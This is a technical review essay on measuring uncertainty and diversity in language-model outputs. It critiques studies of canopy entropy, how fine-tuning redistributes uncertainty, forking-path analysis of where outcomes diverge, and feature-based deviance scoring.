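$$\left|\widehat{\text{CE}} - \text{CE}^\star\right| \le H_{\max}\,\nu\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{PM}\right)} + g(T)$$

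Here $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible local entropy, $\nu$ is the square root of the mean squared length, and $g(T)$ is the entropy lost by stopping at $T$ tokens.

The bound helps in deciding how many prompts and rollouts to use. With 100 prompts and 100 rollouts per prompt, using ten times as many rollouts would reduce the sampling term by less than 1%, while using four times as many prompts would halve it. More rollouts also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

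The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee of accuracy. With ν at 500 tokens, $H_{\max}$ at log 100 and δ at 5%, the sampling term alone is about 1,000 nats, more than most of the totals in the study. The reported standard errors come from a bootstrap instead. Cheng and colleagues drew 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, kept each prompt's rollouts together, and repeated this 2,000 times. For stories by the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, the estimate was 454 nats with a standard error of 28.

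The appendix also gives a tighter bound, in which the error from the choice of prompts depends only on how much mean length varies between them. This bound can't hold in general, because if every answer to every prompt had the same length, that error term would be zero even though answers to some prompts could still be far more uncertain than answers to others.

### Outputs that never finish

Stopping rollouts at 4,000 tokens can only lower the estimate of canopy entropy. Cheng and colleagues argue that the effect is small because few rollouts reached the limit. No rollouts reached it in 10 of the 12 combinations of fine-tuned model and task. For base models, more than 1% of rollouts reached it in half of the combinations, and the highest rate was 4.32%, for Gemma-3-12B on coding.

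A small share of rollouts can still contain a large share of the tokens. The Gemma base model's canopy entropy of 492 nats and GenPPL of 2.60 imply a mean length of about 515 tokens. The 4.32% of its rollouts that ran to 4,000 tokens contributed about 173 tokens to that mean, or a third of it. If they had continued for another 4,000 tokens at the model's average uncertainty, canopy entropy would have been about 165 nats higher. The entropy lost by stopping at 4,000 tokens may be smaller, since a model stuck in a repetitive loop adds little entropy.

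The theory requires the lost entropy to shrink to zero as the length limit rises. It shrinks quickly if the share of unfinished outputs falls exponentially with length, and more slowly if the share falls as a power of length. Cheng and colleagues report roughly exponential declines. The limit mostly affects base models, so it tends to hide some of the canopy entropy lost in fine-tuning.

### Keeping only the 100 most probable tokens

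The choice of top-k has a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues repeated their main experiments, which used the 100 most probable tokens at temperature 1, with 5,000 tokens. These are the results for stories, with canopy entropy in nats:

| Model | GenPPL, top 100 | GenPPL, top 5,000 | CE*, top 100 | CE*, top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 3.57 | 5.31 | 445 | 626 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 2.28 | 2.35 | 454 | 469 |
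| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 7.40 | 20.1 | 1,320 | 1,996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 2.93 | 8.57 | 471 | 973 |
| Gemma-3-12B, base | 7.98 | 11.7 | 692 | 878 |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | 2.22 | 2.26 | 892 | 917 |

The cut at 100 removes very little entropy from the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, which give the excluded tokens very little probability. It removes much more from the base models and both Llama models.

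Some of this entropy comes from the extra tokens themselves, and some may come from less predictable text that follows them. Like a top-p cut, the top-k cut can also change output length. Based on the figures, the Qwen base model's mean output length on sentence completion is about 529 tokens when k is 100 and 715 when k is 5,000.

The length at which outputs are cut off can change which version of a model has more canopy entropy. With a limit of 100 tokens, fine-tuned Qwen has slightly more canopy entropy than its base model on stories, but with 5,000 it has 25% less. At the longer limit, Gemma's increase after fine-tuning shrinks from 29% to 4%, which is within the margin of error.

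## Whether fine-tuning redistributes uncertainty

A fine-tuned model is less uncertain per token than its base model, but the uncertainty that remains could matter more. For example, a model that always writes "large" instead of sometimes writing "big", but can still write either a ghost story or a love story, has lost entropy while keeping most of its variety. Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has roughly this effect, moving uncertainty to places where it changes what an answer means and keeping long answers informative to the end.

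They compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on math problems, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, sampling each token from the 100 most probable at temperature 1. They turned off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Total uncertainty falls, except in some stories

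The arrows run from the base model to the fine-tuned one, with canopy entropy (the total entropy of an answer's length and text) in nats:

| Task | Model | BF | GenPPL | Canopy entropy | Change in canopy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen | 1.23 → 1.16 | 1.23 → 1.17 | 56 → 41 | −27% |
| | Llama | 5.31 → 1.51 | 3.57 → 1.76 | 458 → 108 | −76% |
| | Gemma | 4.98 → 1.15 | 4.56 → 1.16 | 487 → 57 | −88% |
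| Coding | Qwen | 2.08 → 1.21 | 1.68 → 1.23 | 207 → 81 | −61% |
| | Llama | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.16 → 1.27 | 326 → 126 | −61% |
| | Gemma | 3.24 → 1.04 | 2.60 → 1.04 | 492 → 16 | −97% |
| Sentence completion | Qwen | 4.20 → 1.55 | 4.77 → 1.68 | 826 → 112 | −86% |
| | Llama | 7.80 → 2.53 | 6.73 → 2.32 | 969 → 188 | −81% |
| | Gemma | 9.49 → 1.71 | 8.81 → 1.78 | 1,084 → 513 | −53% |
| Stories | Qwen | 4.03 → 2.11 | 3.57 → 2.28 | 445 → 454 | +2% |
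| | Llama | 8.24 → 3.07 | 7.40 → 2.93 | 1,320 → 471 | −64% |
| | Gemma | 8.68 → 2.16 | 7.98 → 2.22 | 692 → 892 | +29% |

BF and GenPPL fell in all 12 comparisons, mostly by 60% to 80%. They fell less for Qwen on math, coding and stories, and least on math, by about 5%, where its base model already had little uncertainty at most steps. Canopy entropy fell by 27% to 97% in math, coding and sentence completion. For Gemma on coding, the effective number of programs per prompt dropped from about $10^{214}$ to about 11 million.

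The results for stories were mixed. Qwen's increase of 1.9% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a 64% decrease, and only Gemma showed a clear increase.

Gemma's canopy entropy rose after fine-tuning because its stories became longer. Dividing canopy entropy by the logarithm of GenPPL gives a model's mean output length, which rose from about 330 to 1,120 tokens for Gemma's stories. This increase more than offset the fall in entropy per token from 2.08 to 0.80 nats. Llama's stories became more predictable and also shorter, going from about 660 tokens to 440.

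Cheng and colleagues write that fine-tuned models generally produce longer outputs. By the same calculation, mean length clearly rose in only five of the 12 comparisons. They base their claim on the distribution of lengths on a logarithmic scale, where a few very long base-model outputs count for less than they do in a mean. A typical answer may well have become longer even where the mean did not.

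The gain for Gemma also depends on the setup. It nearly vanished when the models sampled from their 5,000 most probable tokens, and canopy entropy fell in the other 11 comparisons. When the prompt contained five example answers, canopy entropy fell in all 12, including by 46% for Gemma's stories. The examples were short, and the fine-tuned models wrote much shorter answers when given them. Fine-tuning can therefore maintain or increase the total number of effective outputs, but only when it makes the model write longer outputs.

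### Longer answers and their entropy rates

The case for redistribution rests more on the length–entropy correlation, which is positive when a model's longer answers to a prompt have more entropy per token than its shorter ones. The table gives it for the base and fine-tuned versions under all three setups:

| Task | Model | Top 100 tokens | Top 5,000 tokens | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
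| Math | Qwen | −0.02 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.10 | −0.05 → 0.14 |
| | Llama | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.10 → 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.49 |
| | Gemma | −0.13 → 0.23 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.23 |
| Coding | Qwen | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.28 → 0.62 | −0.05 → 0.37 |
| | Llama | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.20 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.29 |
| | Gemma | −0.27 → 0.40 | −0.15 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.49 |
| Sentence completion | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.16 |
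| | Llama | −0.26 → −0.29 | 0.12 → −0.18 | −0.44 → −0.09 |
| | Gemma | −0.23 → 0.15 | −0.12 → 0.16 | −0.12 → 0.31 |
| Stories | Qwen | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.06 → 0.19 | −0.25 → 0.09 |
| | Llama | −0.24 → −0.13 | 0.20 → 0.41 | −0.44 → −0.22 |
| | Gemma | −0.17 → −0.02 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.04 → 0.11 |

In the main setup, the correlation rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The only fall, for Llama on sentence completion, was about the size of its standard error. Rank correlations rose in all 12. The shift was largest in coding, where Qwen went from −0.41 to 0.61. It was smaller in stories, where only Qwen ended with a clearly positive correlation.

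Cheng and colleagues conclude that a base model's longer answers tend to become redundant, while a fine-tuned model keeps adding information. The numbers are also consistent with several other accounts. In coding, for example, one answer might contain only a function and another the same function followed by an explanation. Explanations can be worded in more ways than code, so the longer answer would have a higher entropy rate. This would produce a positive correlation between length and entropy rate even if every program were the same.

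### Position within an answer and length across answers

These results may seem to conflict with the earlier finding that BF tends to fall along an output, in fine-tuned models too. But the decline in BF concerns early and late positions in the same outputs, and the length–entropy correlation compares short outputs with long ones. Both patterns can hold at once, as in this invented example:

| | First half | Second half | Whole answer |
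|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 100 tokens | 0.8 bits per token | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Long answer, 200 tokens | 1.2 bits per token | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Entropy falls along both answers, but the longer one has the higher average, so the correlation is positive.

The two patterns are still related. Suppose every answer followed the same curve, with 1 bit of entropy per token for the first 100 tokens and 0.5 bits after that. A 100-token answer would average 1 bit per token and a 200-token answer 0.75, so length and average entropy would be negatively correlated. The negative correlations for base models could therefore come entirely from entropy declining along each output. If a model's entropy declines but its correlation is positive, its long answers must have higher entropy than its short ones at comparable positions.

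Cheng and colleagues also plot the average entropy per token up to each position, among outputs that have not yet ended. Their curves decline for base models and are steadier for fine-tuned ones. Yang and colleagues calculated BF separately for every five tokens and found a decline in both kinds of model. Cheng and colleagues' average includes all earlier tokens, so it changes slowly and hides some of a late decline. Short outputs also leave the average when they end. If the remaining outputs have higher entropy rates, the curve can stay level while entropy falls within each of them. The studies also used different sampling cuts, so their curves need not match.

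### Base models that don't answer the question

A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, and Cheng and colleagues call the result a "completion trap". One of their prompts describes Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asks for a creative solution to her problem. Llama's base model added a question about how she could decide what to do. Gemma's base model wrote that there would be partial credit for good ideas, as if finishing an exam paper. When coding prompts ended with the mark that closes a code block, base models often wrote nothing, so the researchers removed the mark.

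Fine-tuned models had the opposite problem on sentence completion. They received the unfinished sentence as a user's message and sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of finishing it. The drop in canopy entropy on this task is therefore partly due to the difference between continuing a text and replying to a person.

Such failures could also affect the correlation. A base model that stops after one unpredictable sentence produces a short output with a high entropy rate, and one that gets stuck in a repetitive loop produces a long output with a low rate. Mixing the two gives a negative correlation that is weak evidence of how the model writes when it does answer. Fine-tuning would then raise the correlation just by making the model answer.

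The five-example prompts test this explanation, since the examples show a base model what an answer looks like. With these prompts, the correlation still rose after fine-tuning in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six for stories and sentence completion, so completion traps can't account for the whole shift. The examples changed the results more in math and coding. The correlation for Gemma's base model went from −0.13 to 0.51 on math and from −0.27 to 0.58 on coding, and both values are higher than those of its fine-tuned version.

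The examples often led base models to answer the question and then invent more questions and answers in the same format. On math, the canopy entropy of Gemma's base model rose from 487 to 2,560 nats, and its mean output length rose from about 320 to 1,900 tokens. Most of that entropy presumably comes from the invented problems. New problems are also harder to predict than the solution to a given one, which could explain why longer outputs had higher entropy rates. Cutting each base-model output after its first answer and discarding outputs with no answer would make the comparison fairer.

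### High entropy is not the same as information

In information theory, a source with more entropy per symbol conveys more information per symbol, so random characters are extremely informative in this technical sense. But the name "information conveyance" also suggests that the reader learns something, which entropy alone can't establish.

Errors can also raise entropy. Cao and colleagues explain the rising uncertainty of their base models this way, since one very unlikely token can derail the text that follows. Text reads as incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

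A language model with a small error can still have an entropy far from its log loss late in a text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* gives a bound on this gap. If the model differs from the true distribution by a KL divergence of ε, the gap at step t is at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. For ε = 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.11 nats at the first token and 3.2 nats at the thousandth, though the gap in real models may be well below it.

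If derailed answers also take longer to end, errors will produce a positive length–entropy correlation. The runs with 5,000 tokens can test this, although Cheng and colleagues present them only as a robustness test. Allowing an extra 4,900 less probable tokens should cause more derailments, mainly in models that give those tokens some probability. All 12 base-model correlations rose, as did all four for the fine-tuned Llama model, where the correlation went from −0.13 to 0.41 on stories and from 0.38 to 0.69 on math. The fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models give the extra tokens hardly any probability, and their correlations barely changed.

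Part of this rise may come from how local entropy is measured, because it counts the extra tokens even when the model doesn't draw them. The Llama math result, which has the study's highest correlation (0.69), is hard to interpret as better communication. As discussed in the previous section, a few long, very uncertain answers probably account for most of the entropy in this test, so the correlation probably comes from the model occasionally losing track of the solution to a math problem.

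A high correlation may not be a good target either. Cao and colleagues found that the average of −log p in human writing was nearly level across positions, and a well-calibrated model would have a similarly level entropy curve. If long and short human answers also have similar rates, the ideal correlation is near zero. Qwen's correlation of 0.61 on coding would then be further from the ideal than its base model's −0.41.

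### From uncertain tokens to different meanings

More direct evidence on redistribution comes from comparing entropy with differences in meaning. The two can come apart, as with near-synonyms, which add entropy without adding meaning. Yang and colleagues give the opposite case of a model that takes one token 99% of the time and another, which leads to a wildly different text, 1% of the time. Its BF is close to 1, although it can produce two very different texts. (Two of its outputs will differ only about 2% of the time, so a measure based on average distance would also be low.)

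Cheng and colleagues took each set of 100 answers that one model gave to one prompt and calculated two numbers: the average entropy rate $R$, and the semantic diversity $D$, meaning the mean cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. Four tasks, 100 prompts and six models give 2,400 such pairs. They then fitted a regression for quantities between 0 and 1. Its core is

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \alpha + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 R F + \dots$$

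Here $\mu$ is the expected diversity, and $F$ is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model. $R$ is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining terms adjust for output length, task, prompt and model family.

The slope was 0.688 for base models ($\beta_1$) and 2.011 for fine-tuned models ($\beta_1 + \beta_3$), which is 2.9 times as steep. The separate effect of fine-tuning, $\beta_2$, was −0.325. Cheng and colleagues interpret these estimates to mean that fine-tuning lowers baseline diversity but makes the remaining uncertainty more productive.

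The near tripling is in the slope on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds μ/(1 − μ), not in semantic diversity itself. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy rate multiplies these odds by 2.0 for a base model and by 7.5 for a fine-tuned one. Starting from a diversity of 0.2, that would raise a base model to 0.33 and a fine-tuned model to 0.65. A line can become steeper without the points lying any closer to it, so the result doesn't support the abstract's claim that "correlation strength" triples.

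The higher slope appeared in every variant of the analysis, but the ratio varied:

| Variant | Base slope | Fine-tuned slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.688 | 2.011 | 2.9 |
| Top 5,000 tokens | 0.562 | 2.059 | 3.7 |
| Model family as a fixed effect | 0.686 | 2.007 | 2.9 |
| Same encoder, instructed to cluster texts | 0.515 | 1.621 | 3.1 |
| Different encoder (E5-Mistral) | 0.295 | 1.356 | 4.6 |
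| Vendi score instead of mean distance | 0.576 | 1.615 | 2.8 |
| Semantic clusters chosen by a language model | 0.659 | 1.104 | 1.7 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.115 | 0.598 | 5.2 |

Some of the adjustments depend on the encoder. At the same entropy rate and length, answers to a math problem scored as more diverse than sentence completions with the main encoder but less diverse with E5-Mistral. The difference in slopes appeared with both encoders, so it isn't an artifact of one of them.

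### A steeper line at a lower level

A steeper slope doesn't mean that a fine-tuned model gets more variety out of a given amount of uncertainty. That depends on the height of the line as well, and the published coefficients allow a rough estimate. Judging from the BFs for the 24 combinations of model and task, the average entropy rate is about 1 nat per token, with a standard deviation of about 0.73. For sentence completion, leaving out the terms for length, the formula then gives these expected diversities:

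| BF | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2.7 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 4.0 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The lines cross at a BF of about 3.3. Above that point, the regression predicts more semantic diversity for a fine-tuned model than for a base model with the same entropy rate. But in the main setup, which supplied the data for this regression, the highest average BF of any fine-tuned model was 3.07, for Llama's stories, and most were below 2. In that range, the regression predicts less semantic diversity for a fine-tuned model than for a base model with the same entropy rate. Cheng and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is in tension with their conclusion that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty into meaning more efficiently.

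The estimate has its own weakness because the two groups overlap so little. Base models had BFs from 1.23 to 9.49, but 10 of their 12 averages were above 2.7, while 11 of the 12 averages for fine-tuned models were below 2.7. Most of the table therefore compares one group's data with an extrapolation of the other group's line.

The lack of overlap also raises the possibility that both kinds of model follow the same curve. Mean cosine distance has a ceiling, so it hardly rises once nearly all answers differ. Suppose that an encoder gives two unrelated stories a distance of 0.5, since both are still stories on the same theme. With m equally likely kinds of story, the mean distance is 0.5(1 − 1/m):

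| Kinds of story | Mean distance | On the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.51 |
| 20 | 0.475 | −0.10 |
| 40 | 0.488 | −0.05 |

Doubling the number of kinds raises the logit by 0.59 at the low end and by 0.05 at the high end. The logit scale would straighten this curve if the ceiling were 1, but not if it is 0.5. Fine-tuned models lie at the low end, where the curve is steep, and base models at the high end, where it is nearly flat. Straight lines fitted separately to the two groups would therefore have different slopes even if fine-tuning had no effect on the relationship between entropy and meaning.

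The analysis can't rule this out. Cheng and colleagues let the effect of length follow a flexible curve, but they assume a linear effect of entropy rate in every version of the regression. Fitting a curve for entropy rate too, or comparing only base and fine-tuned models with similar entropy rates, would separate the two explanations. They could also lower a base model's temperature until its entropy rate matched that of its fine-tuned version, then compare the diversity of the two models' answers.

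The version with semantic clusters may be less affected by this problem. The language model GPT-5.6-Luna compared pairs among 24 answers to each prompt, and a pair counted as similar only if the model classified it as similar in both orders of presentation. The diversity score was the entropy of the resulting clusters. This score also has a ceiling, reached when all 24 answers are in separate clusters, but the regression treats such cases as a separate category. The ratio of slopes fell to 1.7, the lowest of any version. A smaller ceiling effect could explain this, although the researchers also changed other parts of the regression.

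The slopes of 0.659 and 1.104 in the cluster analysis compare different models on the same prompt. The analysis also compares prompts, and there higher average entropy did not go with more varied meanings. The coefficient was −0.29 for base models, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.83 for fine-tuned models. If fine-tuned models generally turned uncertainty into differences in meaning, the prompts that make them more uncertain should also produce more clusters.

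The main regression is also open to a possible objection because it gives each task a single adjustment for all models. If fine-tuning reduced both entropy and diversity more in coding than in stories, this contrast would make the fine-tuned slope steeper, whatever happened within each task. The five-example analysis addresses this by giving each of the 24 combinations of model and task its own baseline. Both slopes became much smaller, but the ratio between them grew to 5.2. Differences between tasks therefore don't fully explain the difference in slopes, although it could still come from a ceiling.

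### Removing entropy without losing coverage

Redistribution in a stricter sense is possible in theory. A model would have to give up excess uncertainty while still assigning as much probability as before to the things people write. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can do this if other models can learn to predict future entropy, meaning the total uncertainty of the rest of the text. It changes the probability $p(y_t)$ of each possible next token to

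$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t)^{1+\alpha_t} \, e^{-\alpha_t F(y_t)}$$

where $F(y_t)$ is the future entropy if the model chooses that token, and $\alpha_t$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that two tokens are equally likely, but one leads to 2 nats of further uncertainty and the other to 10. With α = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. Ordinary temperature would leave them equal, because it takes no account of what comes later.

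The procedure works backwards from the last position, choosing each $\alpha_t$ to minimize log loss on human text. If the predictions of future entropy are accurate, the adjusted model's entropy nearly matches its log loss, and its log loss is no higher than before. Nobody could run it in practice, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

The instruction-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested did not achieve this, because their log loss rose as their entropy fell. However, a change of style alone could also have raised log loss. Measuring log loss on many people's answers to the same chat prompts would be a fairer test of whether fine-tuning preserves the range of things people say.

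## Finding where in the tree outcomes diverge

Neither the average entropy of a model's answers nor the local entropy of a single token can show which tokens lead to different meanings. In the red/blue tree from the first section, the choice between "red" and "blue" and the choice between "sky" and "sea" each have 1 bit of entropy, but only the first matters to someone who just wants to know the color. To tell these choices apart, a method has to assign an outcome to each complete text, such as a color, a final answer or a kind of story, and then compare the outcomes that follow different branches.

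### What entropy can and can't detect

A forking token is a token whose replacement sharply changes the distribution of final outcomes. Some papers, such as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), use the term more loosely, for every high-entropy token in a model's step-by-step reasoning, including many connecting words like "however", "thus" and "because". Such a word may introduce a new line of thought, or it may just be one of several ways to start a sentence. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

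A large fork requires some entropy in the next token. Suppose the next token is "so" with a probability of 0.95. Even if every alternative led to a different answer, writing "so" could change the probability of an answer by at most 5 percentage points, because the alternatives accounted for only 5% of the outcomes. More generally, by the chain rule, the entropy of the final answer is the sum of the expected information each token gives about it, and no token's expected information can exceed its local entropy. If the outcome in the red/blue tree is the color, the first token gives 1 bit and the second gives nothing. Entropy can therefore narrow the search for forking tokens, but confirming one requires sampling what comes after it.

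Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, search for forks by taking the positions in an output with the highest entropy, replacing each token with its most probable alternatives, and sampling several continuations. High entropy alone can be a false alarm, as in their example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely. A position counts as a fork if, for any alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a threshold. The test doesn't control for how often the answer changes when the original token is kept. If 40% of continuations reach a different answer even with the original token, a synonym will also produce about 40%, and the position may count as a fork although the replacement changed nothing.

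Pang and colleagues used the test to compare differently trained versions of Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. After SFT on worked examples followed by RLVR, the forks were often at words like "different", "not" and "operating income". After RLVR alone, they were more often at "but", "if" and "because". Pang and colleagues conclude that the combined training taught the model the reasoning pattern the task needs. Part of the difference may be trivial, since "different" can be the model's answer.

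### Following every likely alternative

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, measure outcomes all along an output. One of their examples is a question about the current British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it is likely to answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. Their procedure, forking-path analysis, has five steps:

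1. Generate one output by greedy decoding. This is the base path.
2. At each position, list up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each of these tokens, keep the base path up to that position, insert the token and sample 30 continuations.
4. Have a second language model extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Combine the answers, weighting each inserted token by its probability.

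The result for position t is the outcome distribution

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \, o_{t,w}$$

where $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$. In a physics question, for example, the model was about to write an acceleration. The next token was "9" with a probability of 54% and "8" with a probability of 29%. The possible answers included 9.8 and 8.9 m/s², and 8.9 was correct. The outcome distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote "9", and then collapsed onto 9.8.

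The published formula also weights each sampled continuation by its probability. Taken literally, this counts probability twice, because likely continuations already appear more often in a sample. A plain average of the 30 answers would be unbiased.

Bigelow and colleagues look for forks in two ways. One is a change-point model, which searches for positions where the outcome distribution changes suddenly. To simplify the search, they reduce each distribution to its distance from the starting distribution, so the model can miss a switch between two answers if the distributions before and after it are equally far from the starting one.

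The other method, survival analysis, looks at the alternatives that the base path didn't take. At each position, the hazard $h_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that would have moved the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. The survival rate is the chance of avoiding all such tokens:

$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

A hazard of 3% at each of 50 positions gives a survival rate of 22%. (The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise as the output gets longer. Its falling curves fit the version above.)

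They applied both methods to GPT-3.5, using 30 prompts from each of seven tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Outputs with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Tracks whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joins the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Answers multiple-choice math problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solves math word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
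| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combines several facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Writes a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and most of the probability moved to Mia Sara. Near the end of the output, this wrong answer had almost 100% of the probability, so measuring confidence only there would have missed the earlier uncertainty. The resampling test in *Beyond Surface Alignment* would also have missed the fork, because it always cut outputs at token 25 or 200.

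Some forks were at tokens that seem unimportant. In a math problem whose correct answer was 21, the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis. Bigelow and colleagues also report a fork between a space and a colon. Many change points in LastLetter, AQuA and MMLU are unsurprising because they came near the end of the response, where the model may simply have been writing its answer. The story task provides little evidence about fiction, since the only outcome was which of two given endings the model used.

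They also found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point. Many of the clearest change points were at high-probability tokens. These tokens can't cause a large change, for the reason given above, so some of these points are probably noise or mark the position just after the fork. For example, "Sara" is nearly certain once the model has written "Mia".

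The survival rates are harder to interpret. In the coin task, the outcome distributions barely moved, and Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the model's answer was fixed from the start, but the mean survival rate was only 0.20. With two possible answers, their threshold corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. If 99% of rollouts end in the same answer, no more than about 2.4% of rollouts can reach a point where the other answer has a 42% chance. The low survival rate may come from sampling noise. The calculation also adds up the risks along the whole base path, although many rollouts leave that path early through a harmless alternative.

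### Reducing the number of samples

The analysis used about a million tokens per output, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5, or roughly $500 for the whole study. The estimates were still noisy. If an answer's true probability is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so a curve of such estimates fluctuates even where the true probability is constant.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this noise by sampling much more. They sampled 200 continuations for each likely alternative on 100 MMLU questions, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. They did this at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes longer reasoning. The error shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the noise comes only from random sampling.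 When they collected 1,000 continuations for two of the questions, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps. Most of the small fluctuations in the earlier curves were therefore probably noise, which makes text generation look less chaotic than the original paper suggested.

Smooth curves mean that neighboring positions provide information about each other. The new method first divides an output at its likely change points, then pools the answers from nearby positions within each segment. Cross-validation, which checks predictions against samples left out of the calculation, determines how many change points to allow and how widely to pool. Pooling never crosses a change point, since that would blur the fork. For the Llama model, this was equivalent to multiplying the number of samples by the following factors:

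| Continuations per alternative | Sampling at every token | Sampling at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Together, smoothing and wider spacing cut the budget to about an eighth, with a small increase in error. For example, sampling 15 continuations at every fourth token instead of 30 at every token would cost about 25 cents per output at the original prices.

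The savings are least reliable at the forks. Smoothing improved the estimates near moderate forks, gave no advantage near large ones, and was slightly worse than using the raw data near the largest. Sampling at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks and largely missed the forks. It would make more sense to look for large forks with a coarse search, then sample heavily around each suspected jump. *Forking Fast* tested only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so the savings may differ for stories or larger models.

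### Scoring the features of a text

Stories have no final answer to extract. Rios-Sialer therefore lets the user choose the features that matter and score each text on them from 0 to 1. A feature's default after an opening $x$ is its expected score over all the texts that could follow:

$$\bar{\alpha}_i(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\alpha_i(y)$$

Here $\alpha_i(y)$ is the score of text $y$ on feature i. The deviance of a text measures how far its n scores are from these defaults:

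$$d(y \mid x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\alpha_i(y) - \bar{\alpha}_i(x)\right)^2}$$

The term "deviant" comes from queer theory and doesn't imply that a text is bad. Because the defaults depend on the opening, the same story can be typical after one opening and deviant after another.

We calculate the effective number of features by dividing each default by the sum of all the defaults, computing the entropy of these shares and taking its exponential. In the earlier example, a model named Edinburgh as the capital of Scotland seven times out of ten and Glasgow three times. If the features are "names Edinburgh" and "names Glasgow", the defaults are 0.7 and 0.3. An Edinburgh answer then has a deviance of 0.3 and a Glasgow answer has a deviance of 0.7, so the expected deviance is 0.42. The effective number of features is 1.84, the same as with semantic entropy.

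With one feature for each possible answer, the defaults are the same as the outcome distribution in forking-path analysis, and a forking token is a point where the defaults change abruptly. The framework can also locate other changes, for example by finding the token after which a joke is likely to become toxic.

### The nurse stories

Rios-Sialer tested the framework on the love stories about a nurse from the first section, which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote. In four of the five conditions, the response had to start with a given opening. Each condition produced 201 stories, 200 of them sampled at temperature 1 and one by greedy decoding. Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the nurse was male, whether the nurse was female, and whether the story had a different-sex or a same-sex couple. Each score is the average of their yes-or-no verdicts. The last column follows from the published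 defaults:

| Opening | Expected deviance | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 2.1 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 | 2.3 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.376 | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 | 2.2 |
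| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 | 3.1 |

Of the four openings, only "his partner" made the stories much more varied on these features. The effective number of 2.1 without an opening indicates little variety, because the features overlap. A story about a woman and her husband has two of them, so 201 copies of that story would score exactly 2. Rios-Sialer estimates that about 13% of American nurses are men and uses 16% as a generous upper limit for same-sex couples. Stories matching those shares would have an effective number of 3.0.

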